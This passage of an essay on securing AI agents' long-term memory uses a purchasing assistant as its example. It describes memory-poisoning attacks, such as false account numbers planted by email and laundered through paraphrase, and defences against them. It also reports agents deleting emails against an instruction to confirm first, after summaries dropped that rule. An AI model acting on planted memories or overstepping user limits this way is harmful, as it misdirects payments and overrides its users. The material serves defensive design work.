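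A correct label also does not show that an instruction is still in force. Suppose the manager suspends the 500-euro rule on day 10 for one urgent order and restores it on day 11. Both messages come from the user, so an agent that recalls only the suspension has a trusted entry that permits the payment. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) notes that origin labels alone do not detect repeated, reordered or missing user messages. Its own check requires all of the user's messages in order, but only within one session. For memories that span sessions, the sequence numbers in a raw log could serve the same purpose.

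### Biased answers

Louck's monitor runs only before consequential actions. If the manager asks the assistant for the supplier's account number and then makes the transfer personally, the false number reaches the bank without the monitor running. Showing the number's origin in the answer, as the design intends, would help only if the manager pays attention to it.

A memory system could instead rank trusted entries higher in its search results. Karunanidhi tested a system that adds a bonus for trust to the score for similarity. If $w_s$ is the weight for similarity, $w_t$ the weight for trust and $\Delta_{\text{trust}}$ the difference in trust between two entries, the trusted one ranks higher only while

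$$\Delta_{\text{similarity}} < \frac{w_t\,\Delta_{\text{trust}}}{w_s}$$

In the released version, the right-hand side was 0.175. The false statements copied the wording of likely questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so they still ranked first. The agent answered 31.7% of questions correctly with the ranking and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

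Raising the trust weight increased the limit to $0.35 \times 0.7 / 0.45 \approx 0.544$. In a store where the answers never depended on untrusted material, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%. But when the necessary evidence had arrived through untrusted channels, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, even though the store contained no false statements. The search no longer returned any of that evidence. In nearly all cases, the agent at least said it could not answer.

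A purchasing assistant gets most of its information about suppliers from their emails, so this ranking would hide much of what it needs. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of recalled text that may come from untrusted sources, which would still allow some of those emails to be recalled, but has not tested the idea.

### Summaries of mixed sources

Under the inheritance rule, a summary that combines the manager's messages with one supplier's email is untrusted as a whole. An account number that the manager typed is then no longer trusted, because the assistant summarised it together with a delivery date from the email.

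The more text one label covers, the more text a single untrusted excerpt can restrict. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that if a system labels whole sessions, no untrusted content escapes, but one web excerpt makes nearly everything from that session unusable. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line environment for agents that stores labels with files, so the labels persist between sessions. Each output receives the combined labels of everything that may have influenced it. A notes file could therefore become untrusted as soon as the assistant adds one line based on an email.

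Labels for single entries or claims preserve more. Xu and colleagues give each claim $q$ in a memory no more authority than the least trusted observation that supports it:

$$\text{authority}(q) \le \min\{\text{authority}(o) : o \text{ supports } q\}$$

The manager's number then keeps its authority even when it shares a paragraph with the delivery date. But the system has to correctly identify which observation supports which claim, and *AgentKernel* warns that an attacker may write text that causes mistakes in this step. It accepts that risk and relies on a separate limit on what the agent's tools can do. The uncertainty is hard to avoid because models combine and reword what they read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes distrusting all derived content as safer but likely to prevent much useful work.

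A simpler precaution is never to merge sources with different labels. The assistant could write one entry from the manager's messages and another from the supplier's emails, with only one kind of source in its context each time. This takes an extra model call per summary but avoids tracing individual claims afterwards.

### How many approvals users would face

Louck did not measure how often users would have to approve actions. Suppose the company has 20 suppliers, pays each of them twice a month and has their account numbers stored in the agent's memory from emails. If the register is the only trusted source that can confirm the numbers, every payment lacks a second confirmation, and the manager has to approve 480 payments a year. Someone who approves that many genuine requests may stop reading them.

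The number falls if the assistant takes account numbers from the register and leaves its email notes out of the decision. The payment then passes at step 2 because no untrusted entry supports the value. The company's safety would depend on how carefully its staff update the register, as it did before the company had an agent.

Making approvals reusable also reduces how many are needed. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which a user confirms an exact value for a particular tool, and the agent can then reuse that value with the same tool. The company would need about 20 approvals at the start and one more whenever a number changed. But an approval in PerMIT does not limit the amount, purpose or date of later payments. If the manager approves the false number once, the assistant could keep paying the fraudster, so the 500-euro rule would still need its own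 check.

### Lineage tracking

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, keep a record of how each memory arose. The system signs every entry and links it to the earlier entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the earlier entry $p$ influenced the new entry $c$. With 0 for trusted and 3 for external content, the new entry gets the least safe value among its strong links:

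$$\text{trust}(c) = \max\{\text{trust}(p) : w(p,c) > \tau\}$$

The threshold $\tau$ determines which links count. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link in the chain is above the threshold. In the simplest setting, everything in the context counts fully. Another setting has a second model judge the influence, which avoids marking harmless notes as untrusted but can lose the label. In one of their examples, the judge's estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. At the fifth rewrite it is

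$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the label disappears at that point, because the system treats an entry with no strong links as trusted. An assistant that rewrites its notes every week would reach its fifth rewrite before day 40. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this weakness and offer stricter settings. One blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded source, but it also blocks a legitimate reminder that the user saved directly.

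In the MemLineage paper's scripted tests, the system stopped all three kinds of attack, while signatures alone stopped only one. In a small test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent carried out the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

Louck's lineage rule, which let 47% of laundered attacks succeed, also treats entries without a surviving link as trusted. When Louck changed that default, paraphrased attacks failed, but 74% of attacks echoed through a trusted tool still succeeded. The comparison is less fair to MemLineage's simplest setting, which would keep the email linked to the assistant's note and is therefore close to Louck's inheritance rule. Both designs need a complete record of what the agent had read when it wrote an entry. Louck acknowledges that a value the model pieces together from several fragments in its context could escape the monitor.

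MemLineage also checks each detail of an action separately, whereas Louck's published algorithm checks only one value this way. For example, a rule might accept a payment recipient taken from an authenticated bill or a fresh user request, even if an email is also in the context, but reject one taken from the email. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 actions that had both trusted and untrusted material in their context. Blocking every action with untrusted material in its context stopped all 13. Checking each detail allowed nine and still kept out all the attacker's values.

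Some of those nine worked because the system replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted source. On day 40, it could replace the emailed number with the old one from the register. That would stop the fraud, but if the supplier really had changed banks, the money would go to a closed or disused account.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and tracks those labels as the data moves. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes the aim in agents as preventing untrusted data from influencing tool calls, memory updates and other changes without authorisation. Two well-known designs are CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues) and FIDES (Costa and colleagues).

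Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain how both work. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted content. A second model reads that content but cannot change the program. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's policy checks this record. FIDES keeps one label for the secrecy and trustworthiness of everything the planning model has read, and blocks tool calls that would violate its policy.

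FIDES and CaMeL protect an agent while it carries out a task, and the claims in both papers concern that setting. FIDES comes with a formal guarantee that untrusted data cannot influence protected decisions except in ways its policy permits. CaMeL leaves formal verification to future work. Louck's results for this class of design apply when a company adds long-term memory and discards the labels between sessions, which is a different situation from the one the two papers address. Ouyang and Hou call FIDES's guarantees real and suggest running FIDES on top of MemLineage, which would keep the labels between sessions.

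SPA extends the approach to memory, using an example much like the purchasing assistant's. On Monday an agent saves an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planning model receives only a description of the saved invoice. The number and its label stay hidden until the program runs, and the system rejects any plan that would send an untrusted number to a payment tool.

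When Girrens and Wang switched on the label checks, 0.2% of attacks succeeded in tests spread over several requests. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because legitimate tasks often depend on outside data. An invoice is outside data, so a company could not pay its suppliers under this rule unless someone could approve the account number.

PerMIT gives its planning model a placeholder instead of untrusted content, which becomes readable or usable only after someone confirms it. The confirmation screen shows the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source, so the manager would see that the number came from an email. Jiang and colleagues gave machine-checked proofs that a value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or someone confirmed it for that tool. In their tests, no attack succeeded on Trojan Hippo, the benchmark in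 which a single email plants a dormant instruction.

The proof does not cover whether a confirmation is correct. If the manager approves the fraudster's number, the payment goes through and the theorem still holds. A company can also let a language model confirm values instead of a person, but a convincing email could then fool that model too.

### Rules for the purchasing assistant

PPMF, the defence by Xu and colleagues, requires more authority for riskier actions. Outside content may lead the agent to read more information, but the agent needs the user's recorded confirmation to make a purchase, change a password or cause another external effect. In their tests, when the labels and risk categories were correct, this rule stopped every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed nearly all the confirmed ones. The next table applies this idea to the purchasing assistant and adds Louck's requirement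 for confirmation.

| Action | May an emailed entry trigger it alone? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer a question about the supplier** | Yes | The answer shows that the information came from an email |
| **Draft a payment for review** | Yes | The draft shows the new number beside the old one |
| **Pay the new account** | No | Two independent trusted confirmations, or the manager's approval of this payment |
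| **Change the supplier register** | No | The manager's approval, after a call to a known number |
| **Relax the 500-euro rule** | No | A new instruction typed by the manager |
| **Hold a payment and ask the manager** | Yes | Nothing |

The last row treats caution differently from other actions. An email about a new bank account justifies pausing a payment, though not sending money to that account, because a late payment is much easier to put right than 1,800 euros sent to a stranger. An attacker could still use this rule to delay payments by sending false notices, so the company should limit how long a hold can last before somebody looks at it.

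## Summarising without losing rules or distorting facts

The assistant can accidentally lose the 500-euro rule during compaction, even though only a new instruction from the manager may relax it. Origin labels and approvals cannot protect a rule that is no longer in memory.

Summaries drift in three ways. They omit information, as when the day-20 summary lists suppliers and open invoices but not the approval rule. They distort statements, as when "an email gave a new account number" becomes "the supplier changed its account". They also over-generalise by dropping the limits of a statement. If the manager suspended the approval rule on day 10 for one urgent order, a summary might record that urgent orders need no approval.

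Omissions, distortions and over-generalisations each need a different check. A checker with a list of the rules can find omissions by looking for each rule in the summary, but can find distortions only by comparing the summary with the original wording. An over-generalised entry is harder to catch because it fits the case it came from, so the checker has to ask which conditions are missing.

### Which instructions disappear

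In experiments for *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared once, in the first message. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

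The models differed widely in how many of the three rules their summaries left out. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 on average and never all three. GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, including all three in 80% of its summaries. A language model counted the omissions, and one of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with its counts. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses are probably a little higher.

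The same researchers examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, which contained 269 user constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch. The 500-euro rule is an instruction about how to work, one of the two types lost most often. Summaries contradicted only three of the 269, which suggests that a single compaction omits constraints far more often than it reverses them.

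Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a harsher test. They inserted a single constraint into histories of about 100,000 tokens, some stitched together from many separate conversations. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of these constraints. The figure may be so far below 81% because a rule surrounded by unrelated material is easy to treat as noise, and because most of the summarising models were small or open. But even with 126 natural constraints, taken from real reports of software problems, no summariser kept more than 29%.

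Emphasising a constraint made summaries somewhat more likely to keep it. In one set of agent histories, an open model's summaries kept 9% of plainly stated constraints and 22% of those the user called important. Adding that the constraint applied for the rest of the session raised the 22% only to 24%. The length of the history mattered more, as retention on the same histories reached about 90% when the model had only 10,000 tokens to summarise and fell as the input grew.

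### Whether a missing rule changes behaviour

A missing rule does no harm if the agent never has a chance to break it. Wang and colleagues tested a case where the agent had that chance immediately. They were following up a February 2026 incident in which the OpenClaw assistant deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting. In their test, an agent was told to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until instructed.

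The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It broke the rule against unauthorised deletion in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped that rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five follow-up messages, so they are not 100 independent trials, but the gap is wide.

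The program-building experiments give weaker evidence that dropping a rule from a summary leads agents to break it. Agents later broke the rule in 0.6% of cases where a summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where a summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of 24 dropped rules that came up again and 26 of 137 kept ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations also came before its first compaction, so compaction cannot have caused them. The inbox test may show a stronger effect because the forbidden action was the obvious next step.

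Frequent compaction also did little harm to ordinary task scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 with infrequent compaction to 0.38 with the most frequent.

Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not raise scores, even though the summary included the file's location. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, scoring about 0.24 on the research papers. A raw log alone may not prevent drift, because an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to search the log for it.

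Task scores usually leave out rule-breaking, however. When the researchers gave zero to every run that broke a rule, the average score fell by 0.03 for runs without compaction and by 0.28 for runs with at least 32 compactions. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to break a rule, so compaction may not explain the whole difference.

### How losses add up

A simple model of drift assumes that every compaction keeps the same share $p$ of the rules that remain. After $n$ compactions, the share left is

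$$R_n = p^n$$

If each rule has probability $p = 0.9$ of surviving each compaction, about 73% of the rules would survive three compactions and 35% would survive ten, but real losses do not follow this curve.

*Facts as First Class Objects* describes a test in which a user mentions 20 project constraints once each during an 88-turn conversation. Each constraint differs from the usual choice, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. The next table compares this test and the program-building rules with a constant loss rate, taking $p$ from the first compaction in each case.

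| Test | Compactions | Share kept | Constant rate predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three program-building rules** | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| | 10 | 36% | 2.6% |
| | 15 | 20% | 0.4% |
| | 30 | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| **20 project constraints** | 1 | 91% | 91% |
| | 2 | 62% | 83% |
| | 3 | 46% | 75% |

The program-building rules disappeared much more slowly than they would have at a constant rate, and the project constraints disappeared faster. The loss of constraints also sped up more than the 91% figure suggests. After one compaction, the other 9% were still partly correct and none had vanished, but 37% had vanished after the second.

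The slower losses could arise because some rules are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of the rules have a 42% chance of surviving each compaction and the other half have a 97% chance. About 70% of all the rules would survive the first compaction and 37% would be left after the tenth, close to the observed figures, because most of the vulnerable rules would be lost early. The observed averages also pool different models. The GPT models compacted most often and dropped the most rules, so they dominate the later counts and probably make those losses look larger than they would be for a typical model.

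The project constraints may have disappeared faster because the summaries became tighter. Total compression rose from 9-fold after one compaction to 17-fold after two and 31-fold after three. Later summaries have less room, so they may have to drop rules that the first could keep. A builder who tests only one compaction could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, found that accuracy fell most in the first cycle of compression. They compressed ten software conversations about sixfold, added a new conversation of similar length, and repeated this twice more. A small open model answered 90.1% of questions about the original conversation correctly before compression, 43.2% after one cycle and 36.8% after three. With no context, it answered 11.8% correctly. If every cycle had removed the same share of the accuracy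 above that baseline as the first did, the model would have scored about 17% after three cycles.

The kind of information also mattered. After three cycles, the model correctly answered 62% of questions about the user's general preferences, 36% of those about corrections to its earlier mistakes and 32% of those about project facts. Guessing explains part of the higher score for preferences, since the model got 32% of those questions right with no context, but preferences still survived best after allowing for that.

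A company can't apply the loss rates in these curves to its own assistant, because the rate depends on the model, the available space and the kind of content. The tests also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better summaries.

### Reversible and irreversible compression

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, describe summarising as a rate-distortion problem, a question from information theory about how much accuracy is lost when a message has to fit in less space. Let $Q$ be a later question, $Y$ its correct answer, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible answers and $B$ the size of the memory in bits. Let $H(Y \mid Q)$ measure how uncertain the answer is before anyone consults the memory. If the memory is too small to hold what the question needs, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

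$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Suppose the manager's approval limit could be any of 1,024 equally likely amounts, so specifying it takes 10 bits. A summary that says "larger payments" might keep 2 of those bits, which would narrow the limit to 256 amounts. The formula gives a minimum error rate of $(10 - 2 - 1)/10 = 70\%$, but the actual rate would be nearly 100% with that many amounts still possible. A more capable model cannot recover the limit from that summary, although it can detect that the limit is missing and request it.

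The formula relies on a principle called the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If $S_n$ is the $n$-th summary and the model writes the next one from it, with new material that doesn't mention the old answer again, then

$$I(Y; S_{n+1}) \le I(Y; S_n)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information a summary contains about the answer. The chain can lose the 500-euro figure but never regain it. This is irreversible compression, and it allows losses to accumulate. Compression is reversible if the system keeps the original and can fetch it. A summary written from the original may still omit the figure, but the next one written from the original may include it, so one mistake doesn't limit all later summaries.

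Colaco and Lahjouji had a 1.5-billion-parameter model read a long document containing 12 facts. When each summary overwrote the last, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and it did worst with the most frequent compaction. Recall stayed near 95% when the system instead archived the original text and retrieved the relevant part for each question. The two methods were matched only in how much the model read at once, because the archive used extra storage.

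Their theory also predicts that errors from repeated irreversible summarising grow faster and faster. Losses of project constraints fit this prediction up to the second compaction but slowed at the third. The program-building rules and the results of Dennis and colleagues show slowing losses throughout. The evidence that irreversible losses accumulate is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of the curve.

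A difference between the tests may explain why the archive succeeded while the coding agents gained nothing from a saved history. Each question in the archive test named the missing fact, which gave the system a cue for what to retrieve, but a payment request gives no such cue. Another result in *Facts as First Class Objects* fits this explanation. After a model had compressed 2,000 drug facts about 37-fold, it answered 8 of 20 questions correctly, said it lacked the information for the other 12, and invented nothing. The direct questions exposed gaps that would have gone unnoticed during ordinary work.

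Dennis and colleagues propose storing what the agent learns in the model's parameters instead. Each night, a program extracts facts from the full conversations and uses them to train a small add-on to the model. This kept accuracy at 80% to 82% as conversations accumulated. Each round of training started from the original conversations, so errors did not pass from one round to the next. But the manager could not read an entry stored in parameters or trace it back to an email, so this method is poorly suited to storing account numbers.

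### What repeated rewriting does to lessons

Agents also summarise their own experience into general lessons, such as how to handle a certain kind of invoice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested what happens to such lessons over time in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few example grids.

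GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. It then worked through them for ten rounds, updating its written lessons after each puzzle with the correct solution available. Using those lessons, it solved only 10. The paper's main text reports 54% accuracy, but its abstract reports a 54% failure rate, which does not match the results. When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single update, it solved 18.

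Part of the fall from 100% arises because Zhang and colleagues chose puzzles the model had already solved once, and a model may fail the same puzzle on another try, with or without lessons. Over ten repeated runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% with lessons updated one puzzle at a time and 70.0% with lessons written together. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The 20-point drop between no memory and ten rounds is a fairer estimate of the harm than 46 points.

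That harm is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without memory, the model had solved each of the 33 puzzles in at least five of ten runs. After ten rounds of memory updates, it failed 13 of them in every run.

Stronger models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own memories. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

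| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| **GLM 5.2** | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended below their scores without memory, GLM returned to where it had started, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain. The smaller declines are less certain than the 22-point ones, because one puzzle is worth two points and measuring from the best score in a noisy series exaggerates any later fall.

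One of the three mechanisms Zhang and colleagues identify is misgrouping, in which the model combines experiences that only look alike. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged puzzles of different types. When left to decide for itself, it sorted all six types correctly, but only after 568 examples.

Another is interference, where a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies and then misleads the agent on related tasks. In a simulated science laboratory, one entry listed a lighter or an oven as possibly necessary for changing the state of a substance, which is bad advice for freezing water. In a simulated shop, an entry contained an instruction to keep turning pages until a suitable product appeared, without defining "suitable". Deleting that entry raised one model's successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50.

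The third mechanism, overfitting, comes from a narrow range of experience. After many rounds on similar puzzles, the model could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A purchasing assistant that has dealt with only one supplier could make the same mistake by recording that supplier's habits as rules for every invoice.

### Keeping the original examples

Zhang and colleagues looked for the harmful step by changing what the model could do when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% on this test without memory.

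| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 examples |
|---|---|
| **Rewrite old lessons** | 43.2% |
| **Only add lessons, with the old ones in view** | 50.0% |
| **Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them** | 64.0% |
| **Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones** | 70.0% |
| **Keep the original solutions and write no lessons** | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but these figures don't clearly support that. Forbidding it raised scores by 6.8 points, about as much as they varied between runs. Hiding the old lessons from the model added another 20 points, which suggests that it was copying earlier mistakes into new entries. But a model that can't see the old lessons can't avoid duplicating them. With updates after every eight puzzles, hiding the lessons no longer gave better results, and the lessons eventually overflowed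 the context window.

The researchers also let agents choose whether to keep original examples, delete them or turn them into lessons. The agents mostly kept the originals. Over 400 steps, these agents generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to turn every example into lessons. Disabling lessons worked about as well as giving agents the choice, and agents that read only the lessons did no better than agents without memory.

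According to the abstract, free choice doubled accuracy, but the benefit was less consistent across ten repeated runs. Agents that could choose scored higher than forced ones when updates came after every puzzle (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower when updates came after every eight (39.8% against 47.8%). The high score for leaving the original solutions alone is stronger evidence than the comparison between free and forced updates.

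Original records do not always work better than summarised lessons. On AppWorld, a set of tasks using simulated phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with lessons from a method called ACE and at most 70% with original records. Original records also take up more room over time, and Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent will eventually need some form of abstraction. However, length did not cause the decline they measured, since padding the context to about 790,000 tokens lowered scores by fewer than four points.

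### A procedure for the purchasing assistant

The assistant should keep its short list of standing rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a small model read each user message and add any constraint to a separate list, which the system attached to every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of constraints, compared with 1% to 12% in ordinary summaries. When a model had to choose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. Rewriting the summarising prompt to ask for constraints helped much less. In chats that covered many topics, retention stayed below 40% with the rewritten prompt but reached 90% with the separate list.

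Even 94% retention is too low for important rules. If each of 20 rules independently had a 94% chance of reaching the list, all 20 would reach it only 29% of the time. The company should show the list to the manager, who can add what is missing. Because the extracting model reads only the user's messages, an email cannot add a rule unless somebody pastes it into the chat. The published version only adds constraints, so a builder also has to record changes, such as the suspension on day 10 and its end on day 11.

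An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The payment program therefore has to enforce the limit itself.

For everything else, the assistant should write each summary from the log, never from the previous summary. Retention falls as the input grows, so the system can divide the log into pieces of about 10,000 tokens, or two and a half working days, and summarise each piece once instead of reading the whole log in one pass. Repeatedly merging new pieces into one running summary would lose more rules with each pass. At 90% retention per pass, only 35% of the rules in the first piece would survive ten passes, about the same as the 36% that one open model kept when it summarised 100,000 tokens at once.

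Wang and colleagues found that a summary's length hardly depends on the length of its input, so ten separate summaries would be about ten times as long as one. The assistant should therefore search them and load only the relevant ones. Writing them is cheap, since reading a year's log once costs about $2 at most.

Like any derived memory, a summary should link each claim to its source so a checker can compare the two. It should also keep amounts, dates and conditions. An entry about the urgent order should name that order and give the date the suspension ended.

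Entries should be consolidated only when there is a reason, such as several entries that repeat the same preference or a collection too large to search well. Updating less often also helps. In the puzzle tests, accuracy after 400 examples was 59.0% with updates after every 32 examples and 43.2% with updates after every example. The company should keep the original entries available after a merge and test the merged version on past tasks before the assistant relies on it.

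| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| **Hold rules in a separate list** | Yes. Wang and colleagues tested it in three settings |
| **Have the manager check the list** | Not in these studies |
| **Block forbidden payments in software** | Not as a remedy for drift |
| **Summarise from originals** | Partly. Zhang and colleagues tested single updates on puzzles, and Colaco and Lahjouji tested retrieval from an archive with a small model |
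| **Summarise the log in separate pieces** | No. Wang and colleagues showed only that shorter inputs lose fewer constraints |
| **Link each claim to its source** | Not as a remedy for drift, though searching the log alongside derived memories improved answers in other tests |
| **Consolidate less often** | Yes, on puzzles. Nobody has tested it on business records |
| **Test a merged entry before using it** | Not in these studies |

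The agent should also treat its own lessons as hints. When Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt for a model whose lessons had badly degraded, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt told the model to work from the current examples first and treat any stored strategy as tentative. That instruction suits a lesson about how a supplier usually formats its invoices, but it would be wrong for the 500-euro rule, which is another reason to store rules and lessons separately.

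## Deleting memories and repairing a poisoned store

The advice so far has been to keep the originals, but the law limits how long a company may hold personal information. Some entries, such as the false account number, also do harm for as long as the agent can recall them.

### Who decides what to keep

Hilary Jenkinson, of Britain's Public Record Office, argued in *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922) that archivists should not choose which records to keep. An archivist who destroys records that seem useless adds personal judgement to evidence that archivists value for its impartiality. Jenkinson left destruction to the office that created the records, which would decide based on its own business needs.

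T. R. Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, took the opposite view in *Modern Archives* (1956). Government offices were producing far more paper than anyone could keep or use, so archivists had to help select what to keep. An office can judge which records it still needs, but it has little reason to consider later users, who may want evidence of how the office worked or information about the people it dealt with.

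Archivists also accept that their judgements may change. Mukk, Cremona and Setzer, of Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, note that archivists sometimes say "enduring value" instead of "permanent value", because a record can matter for a long time without mattering forever.

Both arguments apply to an agent, though neither man wrote about software. Jenkinson's objection is a reason not to let the purchasing assistant decide, entry by entry, what to delete, since a stranger's email can influence that decision. Schellenberg's point about later users is another, because the assistant may have no further use for an old email that an investigator will need after a fraud. A company can address both concerns by having people set rules in advance for whole classes of entry and a program apply them.

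### A retention schedule for an agent

Records managers call such a set of rules a retention schedule. It sets how long to keep each class of record and what to do with it afterwards. When records managers destroy records, they document what they destroyed, when, under which rule and with whose approval. The next table is a possible schedule for the purchasing assistant, with suggested periods that nobody has tested.

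| Class of entry | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| **Payments and approvals in the log, with the messages behind them** | As long as tax and accounting law requires |
| **Other log entries** | One year, to allow investigations and rebuilding |
| **Standing instructions** | Until the manager withdraws them, then as long as the records of payments made under them |
| **Supplier details** | While the company buys from the supplier |
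| **Summaries and lessons** | Until a newer version replaces them |
| **Personal details that the work does not need** | Only until the next daily clean-up |
| **Entries withdrawn after an attack** | Until the investigation and any legal claim end |

Each deletion should leave a short record in the log with the deleted entry's number and class, the date, the rule applied and the name of whoever approved it. The record must not repeat the deleted content. Without this record, an investigator could not tell a routine deletion from a cover-up.

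Software can also choose what to forget by scoring entries. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes MaRS, a memory system that records each entry's type, origin, size and sensitivity score. When the store exceeds its budget, MaRS applies one of six policies. Four delete entries, choosing the oldest, the least recently used, the lowest in priority or a random selection. The fifth replaces groups of entries with summaries, and the sixth combines several of these methods. The combined policy did best over 300 simulation runs, scoring about 0.91 on a measure that includes coherence, completed goals, recall of social facts, privacy and cost.

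That score came from a simulation built for the same paper, and a good average doesn't show that a system meets any particular duty. A policy that deletes whatever the agent hasn't used lately could drop a contract term that matters once a year. A person's legal right to have information erased doesn't depend on how useful it is to the agent.

### Duties to erase and duties to keep

Suppose the supplier's bookkeeper emails on day 12 that an invoice will be late because of surgery. The log contains the email, the assistant saves a note about the bookkeeper's health, and that week's summary mentions the surgery. Months later, the bookkeeper asks the company to erase the information.

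Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, including when the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose. That is clearly true of the operation. The right has exceptions, including for data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. The company can therefore keep the invoice, even if it names the bookkeeper, and the fraudulent email as evidence.

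The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their providers, and the organisations that use them, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

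The Act does not name agent memory, so a company has to work out which parts of a memory system count as logs. The purchasing assistant is probably not high-risk, because buying supplies is not one of the listed uses, but an agent that screened job applicants would be high-risk.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise, and Article 17 of the GDPR exempts data from erasure when a legal obligation requires keeping it. These exceptions don't resolve every conflict between the two laws. A sensible compromise is to keep the record that an event happened, with its time, tool and entry number, and erase personal content that the law doesn't require keeping.

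### Erasing from a log that only grows

Removing the bookkeeper's email from an append-only log would break the log's hash chain. To avoid this, the company can add a deletion marker, a new log entry that makes the search program skip an older one. A marker is enough for the fraudulent email, which the company wants to keep but not recall. However, it does not satisfy the bookkeeper's request, because anyone who opens the log file can still read the original.

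The company can instead encrypt the content of each person's entries under a separate key and destroy the key on request. If $e_i$ is an entry, $k$ the person's key and $c_i$ the encrypted text, the recorder builds the chain from the encrypted text:

$$c_i = \text{Enc}_k(e_i) \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

Destroying $k$ changes neither $c_i$ nor $h_i$, so the chain still passes its checks and the accountant's copy of the latest hash still matches. Old backups of the log also become unreadable, unless someone backed up the key with them. If the chain hashed the readable text instead, someone could still recover a short message after the deletion by checking guesses against its hash.

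The GDPR does not define erasure, so whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasure is a legal judgement. The encryption must also stay secure for as long as copies exist. If an email about two people is encrypted with a single key, destroying that key cannot erase one person's details and keep the other's, so the recorder would have to split such an entry when saving it.

### What remains in derived memories

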